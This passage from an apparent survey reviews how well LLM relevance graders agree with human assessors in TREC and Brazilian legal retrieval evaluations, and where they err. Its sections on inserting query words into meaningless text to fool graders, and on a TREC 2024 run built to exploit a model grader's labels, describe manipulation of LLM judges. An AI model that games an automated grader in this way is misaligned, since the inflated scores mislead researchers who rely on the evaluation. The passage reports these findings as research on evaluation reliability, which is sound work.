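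Those assessors had a written description of each topic and a choice of only two labels. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on TREC's 2019 Deep Learning labels, which use four grades and have no public description of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval academics, with two assigned to each of the 43 queries, regraded every passage that had a grade of 1 or higher and a sample of the irrelevant ones.

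Kappa between the original assessors and the new annotators was only 0.11 to 0.19 on the four-grade scale, depending on the group of annotators. It was 0.28 to 0.31 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or irrelevant. These values are probably lower than they would be for the whole pool, because the sample left out most of the clearly irrelevant passages, on which people tend to agree.

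Many disagreements came from different readings of the query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a person who had a sibling with cerebral palsy and wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who knew both conditions and wanted only the connection between them, so this annotator graded nearly every passage irrelevant. Both readings are reasonable, and a model given only the query also has to choose between them.

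The systems still ranked in much the same order. Tau with the original ranking averaged 0.88 when all the labels came from the new annotators, and 0.90 when Parry and colleagues mixed old and new labels at random. Systems that used a large language model, or that had learned from one, changed rank the most.

Parry and colleagues also scored the annotators as search systems. They sorted each query's passages by the average of the two new grades and scored that ranking against the original labels, which gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best rerankers, RankZephyr and RankGPT, reach 0.78 to 0.80 when they start from a strong first search, so they are about as good as these annotators at predicting the original assessors' judgements.

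Parry and colleagues suggest treating 0.81 as a practical upper limit, because a system that scores higher may have learned the opinions of particular assessors. Similarly, once a model grader agrees with one assessor as closely as people agree with each other, even closer agreement doesn't show that the grader is better.

### GPT-3.5 and the first high correlations

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 regrade all 10,828 question-passage pairs that assessors had judged for TREC's 2021 Deep Learning Track. The prompt contained five examples, and the job cost about $112.

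GPT-3.5's labels matched the assessors' labels poorly. It marked as relevant only 42% of the passages the assessors considered relevant, and 17% of the others. Kappa was 0.26 on binary relevance labels, compared with 0.52 between two kinds of human labels in an earlier study. But GPT-3.5's labels ranked the 63 runs much as the assessors' labels did. The same run came first under both, and Clarke and Dietz (2024) report a tau of 0.86 for nDCG@10 in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*.

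Faggioli and colleagues nevertheless advised against replacing human assessors. They argued that disagreements between people usually don't affect the ranking of systems unless they have a systematic cause. Nobody had shown that a model's errors were equally harmless, and it is hard to look for systematic bias inside a model. They also noted that if human labels are the standard, a grader that was better than the assessors would appear to make mistakes.

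They did think models could help assessors. GPT-3.5 was fairly good at identifying irrelevant passages, so assessors could start with the passages it labelled relevant.

The two kinds of agreement were only loosely connected in a 2024 competition that Rahmani and colleagues documented. Teams labelled 4,423 query-passage pairs, covering 25 queries, from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning Track. Across the 42 sets of labels, kappa on the four grades ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, and tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The table shows five of the sets.

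| Grader | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA's prompt with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on labels from 2019 to 2022 and the competition's own examples | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on labels from 2019 to 2021 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| A simple prompt with GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| A check for ten key facts, with small models | 0.06 | 0.87 |

UMBRELA's labels agreed best with the assessors' by kappa, but 24 of the other 41 sets of labels ranked the systems better by tau. Some of the differences in tau may be noise, since there were only 25 queries. Still, a team that chose its grader by kappa alone could easily pick one that ranks systems worse than another would.

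UMBRELA's kappa of 0.29 is also higher than the 0.11 to 0.19 that Parry and colleagues found between people. This suggests that a low kappa on a four-grade scale isn't by itself a reason to reject a model. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o agrees with TREC's assessors better than another person would, because the two studies used different queries and samples of passages.

### Four labelling procedures at TREC 2024

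TREC's 2024 track on retrieval for chatbots tested grading by models alone and by humans and models together. The organisers collected the queries shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* compares four grading procedures on 77 runs from 19 teams. The tau columns show how well each procedure's ranking of the runs by nDCG@20 agreed with UMBRELA's on the same topics.

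| Procedure | Topics | What the assessors saw | Tau over all topics | Average tau on single topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | The whole pool | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Manual after filtering | 29 | Passages that UMBRELA graded 1 or higher, without the grades | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Manual correction | 30 | The same kind of passages, with UMBRELA's grades | 0.867 | 0.718 |
| Fully automatic | 301 | Nothing | | |

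For the fully manual topics, tau was higher on measures that cover more of the list, at 0.944 for nDCG@100 and 0.929 for recall over the top 100. Most topics had more than 20 relevant passages, so a measure of the first 20 results uses only part of the evidence. The researchers didn't report nDCG@10, which uses even less of it.

The grades themselves differed considerably. On the 27 fully manual topics, UMBRELA gave far fewer zeros than the assessors did.

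| Average number of passages per topic | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 172 | 73 | 57 | 27 |
| UMBRELA | 108 | 115 | 77 | 33 |

UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors overall, but the assessors weren't always right when they disagreed with it. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave a 3 to a passage about cancer in people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while UMBRELA gave it a 0. The researchers took the query to mean the east coast of the United States and agreed with UMBRELA.

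They concluded that UMBRELA can replace assessors for ranking runs, and that human help brought no obvious benefit. Filtering reduced the assessors' reading by about 40%, but neither mixed procedure came closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA alone did.

That comparison favoured UMBRELA because its ranking and the manual ranking came from the same 27 topics, while each mixed procedure had its own topics. Rankings from different topics would differ somewhat even if the same assessor had labelled everything, so although the experiment found no measurable gain from human help, it couldn't have detected a modest one.

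Seeing the model's grades also seems to influence assessors. On single topics, tau with UMBRELA was 0.718 when assessors corrected its grades and 0.553 when they worked independently. The two conditions covered different topics, but assessors who are shown a grade probably often keep it when they are unsure. The organisers had no budget for a second assessor, so nobody knows whether another person's grades would have given a tau above or below 0.890.

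### Disagreement among the best systems

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, so the order of the top systems matters most. Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the systems that scored highest with the manual labels.

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
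| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The system that ranked first with UMBRELA's labels was fifth with the manual labels, and the one that ranked first with the manual labels was sixth with UMBRELA's. One run fell from fifth with UMBRELA's labels to 28th with the manual ones, but its makers had designed it to exploit a model's grades.

Weak systems raise the overall figure because almost any sensible labels put a very good system above a very bad one. Seventy-five systems make 2,775 pairs, and only 190 of those are between two systems in the top 20. If a grader ordered those 190 pairs at random and all the others correctly, its expected tau would still be 0.93. In the results, pairs within the top 20 made up 7% of all pairs but nearly a third of the disagreements.

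This doesn't show that the model graded badly, because the best systems have similar scores and small differences between any two sets of labels can reorder them, even when people made both sets. Parry and colleagues' tau of about 0.9 between human rankings covers both strong and weak systems, and would probably be lower among the strongest.

Using only 27 topics also leaves a lot of noise in the comparison. When the TREC researchers recalculated tau for random subsets of the fully manual topics, it averaged 0.77 with 9 topics and 0.81 with 18, compared with 0.89 for all 27. Disagreements about individual passages partly cancel out as topics are added, so tau would probably have risen further with more manual topics, perhaps among the top systems too.

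Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the differences could be noise, but argue that the evidence is too weak to justify giving up human labels, especially for a collection that others will reuse. On these figures, UMBRELA's labels are good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to establish that a new system is the best.

Otero and colleagues found a smaller drop in agreement at the top of the ranking in five years of the Deep Learning Track. With nDCG over the first 1,000 results, ordinary tau ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and a version that gives more weight to errors near the top was only 0.01 to 0.08 lower. Individual systems could still move a long way, and in 2020, 78% of the runs changed position.

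### Do model labels find the same significant differences?

A paper that claims an improvement normally has to show that the difference is statistically significant. Otero and colleagues tested whether model labels lead to the same conclusions as human labels. In each year of the track, assessors had labelled passages for only some of the queries, and other researchers later used GPT-4 to label the rest. Otero and colleagues compared every pair of runs twice, once on the human-labelled queries and once on the model-labelled ones.

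There were many more model-labelled queries than human-labelled ones, so they repeated the test with random samples of the model-labelled queries, each containing as many queries as the human-labelled set. The table gives the results for nDCG.

| Year | Queries labelled by people | Queries labelled by GPT-4 | Significant differences that GPT-4's labels also found, equal samples | Non-significant differences that became significant, all queries | The same, equal samples |
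|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43 | 157 | 83% | 67% | 42% |
| 2020 | 54 | 146 | 94% | 54% | 37% |
| 2021 | 53 | 424 | 91% | 72% | 36% |
| 2022 | 76 | 424 | 92% | 74% | 45% |
| 2023 | 82 | 618 | 93% | 94% | 67% |

With equal samples, GPT-4's labels reproduced most of the significant differences seen with human labels. But they also produced significant differences in 36% to 67% of the pairs for which human labels showed none. Otero and colleagues call these false positives and conclude that model labels aren't ready to replace human ones.

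The term "false positive" is too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't mean two systems are equally good. A test on 424 queries can detect real differences that a test on 53 misses, and using equal samples did reduce the numbers. The human and model labels also covered different queries, so some conclusions would have changed even if people had labelled everything. Researchers would need to run the same comparison between two sets of human-labelled queries to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

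Faggioli and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels on the same queries. They found significant differences in nDCG@10 for 74% of run pairs with human labels and 69% with GPT-3.5's, so model labels don't always produce a larger number of significant differences. These percentages don't show whether the same pairs were significant with both kinds of labels.

### Four experts and a choice of metric

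The studies so far used English queries and mostly general web text. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on legal documents in Brazilian Portuguese. Four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts independently labelled documents for 46 queries on a scale from 0 to 2. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 then graded the same 812 query-document pairs. Each model was given two prompts, one asking only for a grade and the other asking for a short justification first.

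The experts gave identical labels to 54% of the pairs. For 18%, at least one expert chose 0 and another chose 2. Weighted kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between two experts and 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and an expert. The weighting treats a difference of one grade as a small error, so these values aren't comparable with the kappas for TREC's four grades.

Fernandes and colleagues then ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels, using the experts' average grades as the reference. They treated rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as equivalent, following Voorhees.

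| Metric | Six model graders | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Precision@10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Recall@10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

On nDCG@10, every model grader came closer to the reference than two of the four experts did, even though the reference included each expert's own grades. Some of this gap is due to missing labels rather than bad judgement, because experts 2 and 4 left 99 and 87 pairs unlabelled. But the comparison suggests that, for a team that can afford only one assessor, a model may be no worse than an expert for ranking retrieval systems.

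Asking the models to justify their grades hardly changed how far the grades were from the experts', but it usually improved the ranking. With that prompt, all three models had a tau of at least 0.90 on nDCG@10. More accurate grades didn't guarantee a better ranking. DeepSeek's grades were closest to the experts' average, but Sabiazinho-4 had a higher tau on reciprocal rank (0.94, against 0.83 to 0.85 for DeepSeek).

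Fernandes and colleagues recommend using model labels with nDCG@10 or reciprocal rank, but not with precision or recall. A likely reason is that precision and recall treat all positive grades the same. If a lenient model raises an irrelevant document from 0 to 1, these metrics count it as fully relevant, while nDCG@10 gives it only partial credit. But reciprocal rank also ignores the size of the grade, so this can't be the whole explanation.

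The systems were also harder to separate by precision@10, because their scores with the reference labels all fell between 0.137 and 0.191 and some were tied. With 15 systems, a tau of 0.87 instead of 0.92 means about seven pairs are in the wrong order instead of four. Eight of the systems were versions of BM25. The warning about precision and recall is therefore plausible for small collections with few relevant documents, but it may not hold elsewhere. At TREC 2024, for example, tau was 0.929 for recall over the top 100.

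A follow-up, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026), tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that selects from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On the same NormasTCU documents, Jev's labels matched the reference exactly for 55% of the pairs, and tau was 0.92 for nDCG@10 and 0.90 for reciprocal rank. On Ulysses-RFCorpus, a much larger set of legislative documents labelled by human experts, 65% of the labels matched, and tau was 0.93 for nDCG@10 and 0.92 for reciprocal rank.

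These graders are newer than GPT-4o, but their rankings agree with human ones about as well as UMBRELA's did in 2024. The newer models may still be better at judging relevance. Rankings based on different people's labels agree with each other at a tau of around 0.9, so a better grader has little room to score higher.

Jev's labels agreed most closely with the reference labels on JurisTCU, a collection of court decisions (weighted kappa 0.82). But a language model produced those reference labels, and an expert only reviewed them. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the expert's review was fully consistent with the model's labels, and JurisTCU's creators warned that people tend to accept a label they have already seen. So the 0.82 may largely measure agreement between two models. On NormasTCU, where the experts worked independently, the model graders agreed much more with one another (0.63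 to 0.91) than with the experts (0.32 to 0.53).

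## What systematic mistakes do model graders make?

Model graders probably agree with one another more than with experts partly because they tend to err in the same direction. Their best-documented mistake is overrating, which means giving a document a higher grade than a human assessor did.

### Overrating

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, using versions of the UMBRELA prompt. On a scale of 0 to 3, 45% to 67% of a model's grades were higher than the assessor's and 5% to 12% were lower. The average grade was 0.5 to 0.9 too high. Most errors were mild, since the models often gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

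The imbalance is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a grader can overrate an irrelevant passage but can't underrate it, and about two-thirds of the 2020 passages were irrelevant. A program that picked grades at random would have overrated about 62% of that year's passages and underrated 13%. Yu and colleagues describe a system-wide bias rather than random fluctuation, but much of what they measured could be poor grading by small models, whose kappa with the assessors was below 0.24.

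Larger models are a better test. The table compares the shares of positive grades on the same two collections. The figures for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B come from *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*. Those for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, come from *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026).

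| Grader | Graded 1 to 3, 2019 | Graded 1 to 3, 2020 | Graded 2 or 3, 2019 | Graded 2 or 3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC assessors | 44% | 32% | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 20% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b, query only | 69% | 61% | 29% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a written-out need | 60% | 52% | 11% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 46% | 49% | 41% |

Every model gave too many positive grades, but the larger models' extra positive grades were mostly 1s. TREC counts only 2s and 3s as relevant when it reduces these grades to yes or no. By that rule, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors in 2019 and about as strict in 2020, while Llama-3.1-8B called nearly two to three times as many passages relevant as they did. The small-model figures therefore don't show how much a large model overrates passages, or even whether it gives too many 2s and 3s.

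Newer models still overrate documents. Fernandes and colleagues' study of Brazilian legal documents included 360 query-document pairs that every expert who judged them called irrelevant. GPT-5-mini gave about half of these a positive grade, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about a quarter. Disagreement between experts can't explain this, because they agreed on these pairs. Over all pairs, the models' grades were on average 0.08 to 0.52 points too high on a scale from 0 to 2, depending on the model and the prompt.

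Some graders are too strict instead. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested three models on Wikipedia articles that people had judged for 120 queries. GPT-4.1-mini recognised nearly 80% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly, but missed 39% of the relevant ones in one year's collection and 28% in the other's. This may be partly because the human judges counted a long article as relevant if it had one useful passage. Llama-3.1-8B was more lenient, recognising over 90% of the relevant articles but only about 30% of the highly ranked irrelevant ones. GPT-4 was also stricter than TREC's assessors with one of the prompts that Thomas and colleagues tried at Microsoft, calling 44% of documents irrelevant when the assessors called 33% irrelevant.

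One way to reduce overrating is to define relevance more strictly. Keller and colleagues had models write a description and a narrative for each query, like those TREC's topic authors used to write, and added them to the grading prompt. Across four open models, the share of passages graded relevant fell from 71% to 60% on the 2019 data and from 63% to 51% on the 2020 data. This closed about 40% of the gap between the models' share and the assessors' lower share.

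But the same change can make a grader too strict about good passages. When the needs were written from the query alone, gpt-oss-120b gave only 11% of passages a 2 or 3. Its kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.37 in 2019 and barely changed in 2020 (0.39 to 0.40). Kappa rose to 0.46 in 2019 and 0.45 in 2020 when the model writing the need also saw one relevant and one irrelevant document, but someone has to label those documents first.

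### Overconfidence and order effects

A grader's confidence is a poor guide to which grades need checking. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the grade it chose. Average confidence was 0.90 to 0.99 for passages that a model correctly called relevant and 0.87 to 0.99 for passages that it wrongly called relevant. A fixed threshold, such as accepting every grade with a confidence above 0.95, would therefore let most errors through.

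Ranking the grades by confidence can still be useful, as it was when Ban and colleagues gave people the pairs that a larger Llama model had graded with the least confidence.

When a grader compares two passages, their order can also change which one it prefers. Yu and colleagues showed their four models pairs of passages with different human grades, once in each order. The model's preference changed with the order in 30% to 45% of pairs. (The paper gives 24% as the lowest figure, but its other results for that test imply 30%.) Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, the preference changed nearly a third of the time. In about three-quarters of all the pairs where the preference changed, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

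When a model preferred the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Asking once in each order and recording a tie when the answers conflict is therefore a good remedy for order bias, though it doubles the number of model calls and leaves many pairs undecided.

Larger models seem less sensitive to order. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on chatbot answers rather than search results. Given two identical answers and the option of a tie, no model favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. This is an easy test, because the tie is obvious. Order could still affect the choice between two different passages of similar quality.

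Swapping the order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points. Combining swapping with explicit criteria and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points and Flash's by 7.5, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Length, style and query words

To test whether graders react to the form of a passage, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary or at greater length. They kept only the rewrites that Gemini judged to have the same meaning, and had the four small models grade them again.

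The active and passive versions got nearly the same grades. Every model graded summaries lower than the originals. Longer versions raised low grades but sometimes lowered high ones. This could be noise, since a grade of 0 can only rise and a grade of 3 can only fall. The lower grades for summaries are more convincing, although some summaries may have lost an important detail.

*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* reports that GPT-4o gave slightly more zeros when it graded summaries of about 80 tokens (roughly 60 words) instead of full passages. Its share of zeros rose from 47% to 50% in 2019 and from 57% to 61% in 2020, which brought it closer to the assessors' share in both years. Llama-3.1-8B's share varied erratically with summary length. In 2020 it gave a zero to 54% of full passages, 30% of 80-token summaries and 63% of 120-token summaries.

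Preferences for length also differ between models. Soumik gave the five larger models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Llama chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often, while Claude chose the shorter one 12 points more often. Formatting had a stronger and more consistent effect. All five models preferred answers with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, by 10 to 76 points. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average. Soumik did not test search results, but a corpus that mixes formatted pages with plain text could trigger the same preference.

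Researchers have worried more that query words mislead model graders, because a word-matching search retrieves many irrelevant passages that contain them. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues had nine models grade passages from TREC's 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks for *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025). The passages that GPT-4o wrongly called relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected, and the other models showed the same tendency.

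To test whether the words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues added them to irrelevant or meaningless text. Most models then gave that text higher grades. With one simple prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about a quarter of the meaningless passages. GPT-4o was much more resistant. Models and prompts with a higher kappa were generally harder to mislead, but the simple prompt had a good kappa and some of the worst results on this test, so checking agreement alone can miss this fault.

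Yu and colleagues tested the effects of wording and meaning separately by adding a single sentence to irrelevant passages. Sentences that contained the query's words but no answer raised some models' grades, while Qwen still gave mostly 0s. Adding the query itself led Gemma to give most of the passages a 3. When the added sentence answered the query in different words, most models gave a 1 or a 2. The researchers see this as a failure to recognise relevance, but under UMBRELA's definitions, 2 is the correct grade for an answer buried in other material.

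Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between query words and errors. Among highly ranked irrelevant articles, the correlation between an article's BM25 score and Llama-3.1-8B's estimate of its relevance was 0.26 to 0.28. They say this contradicts the earlier finding. However, most of these articles probably contained many of the query's words, so there would be little variation to correlate with the model's estimates. Adding query words to a fixed text is a better way to test whether they cause errors.

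A model can also give the right grade for the wrong reason. When Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to copy out the relevant parts of relevant articles, people had highlighted only 53% to 62% of the text it copied. The smaller Llama model did worst on long articles with little relevant text, which suggests that a model can grade an article as relevant because it contains a lot of loosely related material, even if it doesn't contain an answer.

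### Specialist subjects

In specialised collections, relevance often depends on facts that aren't in the query or the document. One query in the Brazilian legal collection was "regimento interno", or rules of procedure. The court has one set of rules for itself and another for its training institute, and later acts have amended both. Someone who works there may know which set people usually want, but a model is given only the query and the document. The experts had no written description of what the searcher wanted either, and they disagreed about queries like this one. Missing knowledge therefore explains only part of the gap between models and experts.

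Expertise also affects how people respond to a model's reasoning. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators reviewed their disagreements with a model about relevance and could keep their own answer, switch to the model's or call the matter subjective. Those who knew the general field switched more often than experts in the specific question. They may sometimes have been right to switch, but a company that checks model grades with generalists could approve errors that a specialist would catch.

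Difficult queries also occur outside specialist collections. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found that disagreements between model graders and TREC's 2019 and 2020 assessors clustered around queries that asked for definitions, concerned policies or were ambiguous. Some of these errors came from models grading too strictly, so a general correction for leniency would make them worse.

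If a general prompt doesn't capture an assessor's standard, a model can learn that standard from examples. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate add-on to a small reranker for each query, using one assessor's labels for that query. About 128 labels per query were enough to rank systems more reliably than by counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. But they chose queries with more than 50 relevant documents, and the Brazilian collection has only about 6.5 per query, so the method may not have enough relevant examples to learn from in a collection like that.

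### When an error changes the ranking

Suppose two systems each return ten different passages for a query. System A returns short passages, and an assessor gives the first five a 2 and the rest a 0. System B returns long passages, and the assessor gives the first four a 2 and the rest a 0. One model grader adds 1 to every grade. Another grades short passages correctly and adds 1 only to long ones. With the grade as the gain and an ideal list drawn from all 20 passages, nDCG@10 is:

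| Labels | System A | System B | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0 of 20 |
| Model that adds 1 to every grade | 0.80 | 0.74 | 20 of 20 |
| Model that adds 1 to long passages only | 0.52 | 0.85 | 10 of 20 |

The second model makes half as many errors as the first, yet it reverses the order of the two systems. The first model's errors add the same amount to both systems' DCG and to the ideal DCG, which narrows the gap in nDCG but can't reverse it. More queries wouldn't correct the second model's mistake if B's passages are always longer.

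Even a uniform shift in grades distorts comparisons between systems when scores are averaged over queries. Adding 1 to every grade preserves two-thirds of the gap between two systems on a query with ten grade-2 passages, but only 18% on a query whose one relevant passage has grade 1, so the second query has much less influence on the average.

Overrating also can't raise every grade by the same amount, because the maximum is 3, and this can change which system scores higher. Suppose one system's two results deserve a 3 and a 0, and another's deserve a 2 and a 1. The first has the higher DCG, 3.00 against 2.63. If a model raises both systems' grades by 1, capping them at 3, the first system gets a 3 and a 1 and the second gets a 3 and a 2. The second now has the higher DCG, 4.26 against 3.63.

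Systems differ in the features that sway graders. On TREC-COVID, TAS-B returned much shorter documents than ANCE, so a grader that marks down short text would favour ANCE. A grader that rewards documents for containing query words would favour BM25, and a grader may also favour rerankers built on a language model similar to its own.

Combining graders helps only when their errors differ. Averaged over Soumik's five models, the preference for longer answers falls to 18 percentage points because some models prefer shorter ones. The preference for formatting still averages 53 points because all five share it. Overrating is also widely shared. All six combinations of model and prompt that Fernandes and colleagues tested gave fewer zeros than any of the four experts, so averaging their grades would still leave the scores too high.

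## Is the evaluation still valid when the system under test uses a language model too?

Many search systems now use a language model to rank their results, and a model grader may make the same mistakes as that model. If both mistake a passage about bear diets for an answer about bear attacks, the system ranks the passage highly and the grader marks it relevant, which raises the system's score. Researchers call this problem circularity, because the system is scored with the same kind of judgement it used to rank its results.

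Soboroff argues that ranking and grading are the same task, because both predict how relevant a document is to a query. A developer can therefore use a grader as a reranker. Sorting the whole pool from the highest grade to the lowest produces the ideal ranking whose score nDCG@10 divides by, so the system scores 1.00 by the grader's labels, however many of them are wrong. A system that sorts only its own first 100 results can score lower only if its first search missed passages with high grades.

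In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) compare this to declaring BM25's top ten results relevant and then testing BM25. BM25 would have perfect precision, and nobody would accept the result.

### The grader as a ceiling

Soboroff also argues that a grader limits what an evaluation can measure. No system can score higher than the ideal list, which comes from the grader's labels, so a system loses points when it correctly disagrees with the grader.

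Suppose ten passages are relevant to a query. A grader recognises eight of them, rejects the other two and wrongly accepts two irrelevant ones. Three systems all return the eight undisputed passages and differ only at ranks 5 and 6. With yes-or-no labels, nDCG@10 is:

| System | Ranks 5 and 6 | Score by the grader's labels | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which sorts by the grader's labels | The two wrongly accepted passages | 1.00 | 0.84 |
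| B, which makes no mistakes | The two wrongly rejected passages | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| C | One wrongly accepted passage, then one that is irrelevant by any standard | 0.92 | 0.84 |

B is perfect and comes last. C beats it without copying the grader, just by sharing one of its errors.

Soboroff concludes that a better new model must score below the old one when the old one supplied the labels. That is true if the old model is also the system it is compared with, as with A and B. But B would still beat a system that returned only five relevant passages, under both the grader's labels and the true ones. The ceiling matters most when the systems are about as good as the grader or make the same errors.

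In an extreme case from 2001, Soboroff labelled randomly chosen documents from TREC pools as relevant, and the best systems looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that such labels give higher scores to systems that return the same documents as other systems, while the best and worst systems both return documents that the others don't.

Human labels set a ceiling too. Parry and colleagues' annotators scored only 0.81 when judged by the original assessors' labels. Unlike a TREC assessor, however, GPT-4o can be part of a search system.

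Soboroff makes an exception for graders that have information the systems lack, such as a model trained on human labels for the test queries. The small graders that Gienapp and colleagues trained on one assessor's labels for each query fit this description.

### What happened at TREC 2024

Clarke and Dietz tested this danger with a real submission to TREC's 2024 track on retrieval for chatbots. Their team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs to set the final order. This was the run mentioned earlier, which ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human assessors'. UMBRELA also used GPT-4o, but with a different grading prompt, so the run ranked higher under UMBRELA without copying it exactly.

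A second run from the same team did better. It reordered the track's baseline run with another grading prompt, which raised the baseline from 9th to 4th by the human labels and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They reordered every submitted run by UMBRELA's labels, keeping the original order among passages with the same grade, and compared the rankings of the reordered runs under human and UMBRELA labels.

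| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.63 | 18% of 1,770 |
| Top 20 | 0.44 | 28% of 190 |
| Top 15 | 0.49 | 26% of 105 |
| Top 10 | 0.38 | 31% of 45 |
| Top 5 | −0.40 | 70% of 10 |

Before the reordering, tau was 0.85 for the top 60 and 0.51 for the top 20. It therefore fell a lot over the whole field but only a little among the top 20, where the two sets of labels already disagreed. The negative value for the top five could be due to chance, because it comes from only ten pairs and a random order would reverse at least seven of them about a quarter of the time.

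The reordering also made the systems more alike, because they all now used the same grades. Similar systems are harder to rank, so tau might have fallen somewhat even with an independent grader. Separating the two effects would require scoring the reordered runs with a different model or a second set of human labels.

The inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which suggests almost no room for improvement. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

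Yet reordering by UMBRELA's labels also consistently improved the systems when humans judged the results. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to use a grader as a reranker, but they then need a different way to measure the result.

### Do graders favour model-based rankers?

Most systems don't contain a copy of the grader, but they may use a related model. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether this is enough to cause bias. They took BM25's top 100 passages for each query in TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections and reordered them with several model-based rerankers. For comparison, they sorted the passages by the TREC assessors' labels, and made worse versions of that list by swapping some top and bottom results. Gemini models graded the passages with UMBRELA's prompt.

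The table gives nDCG@10 for some of these rankings, including two from rerankers that compare passages in pairs.

| Ranking | Assessors, 2019 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2019 | Assessors, 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| Pairwise, with FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| Pairwise, with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
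| Sorted by assessors' labels | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| The same, with first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |

The sorted list scores far higher than every reranker under the assessors' labels, but lower than every model-based reranker under Gemini's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards model-based rankers.

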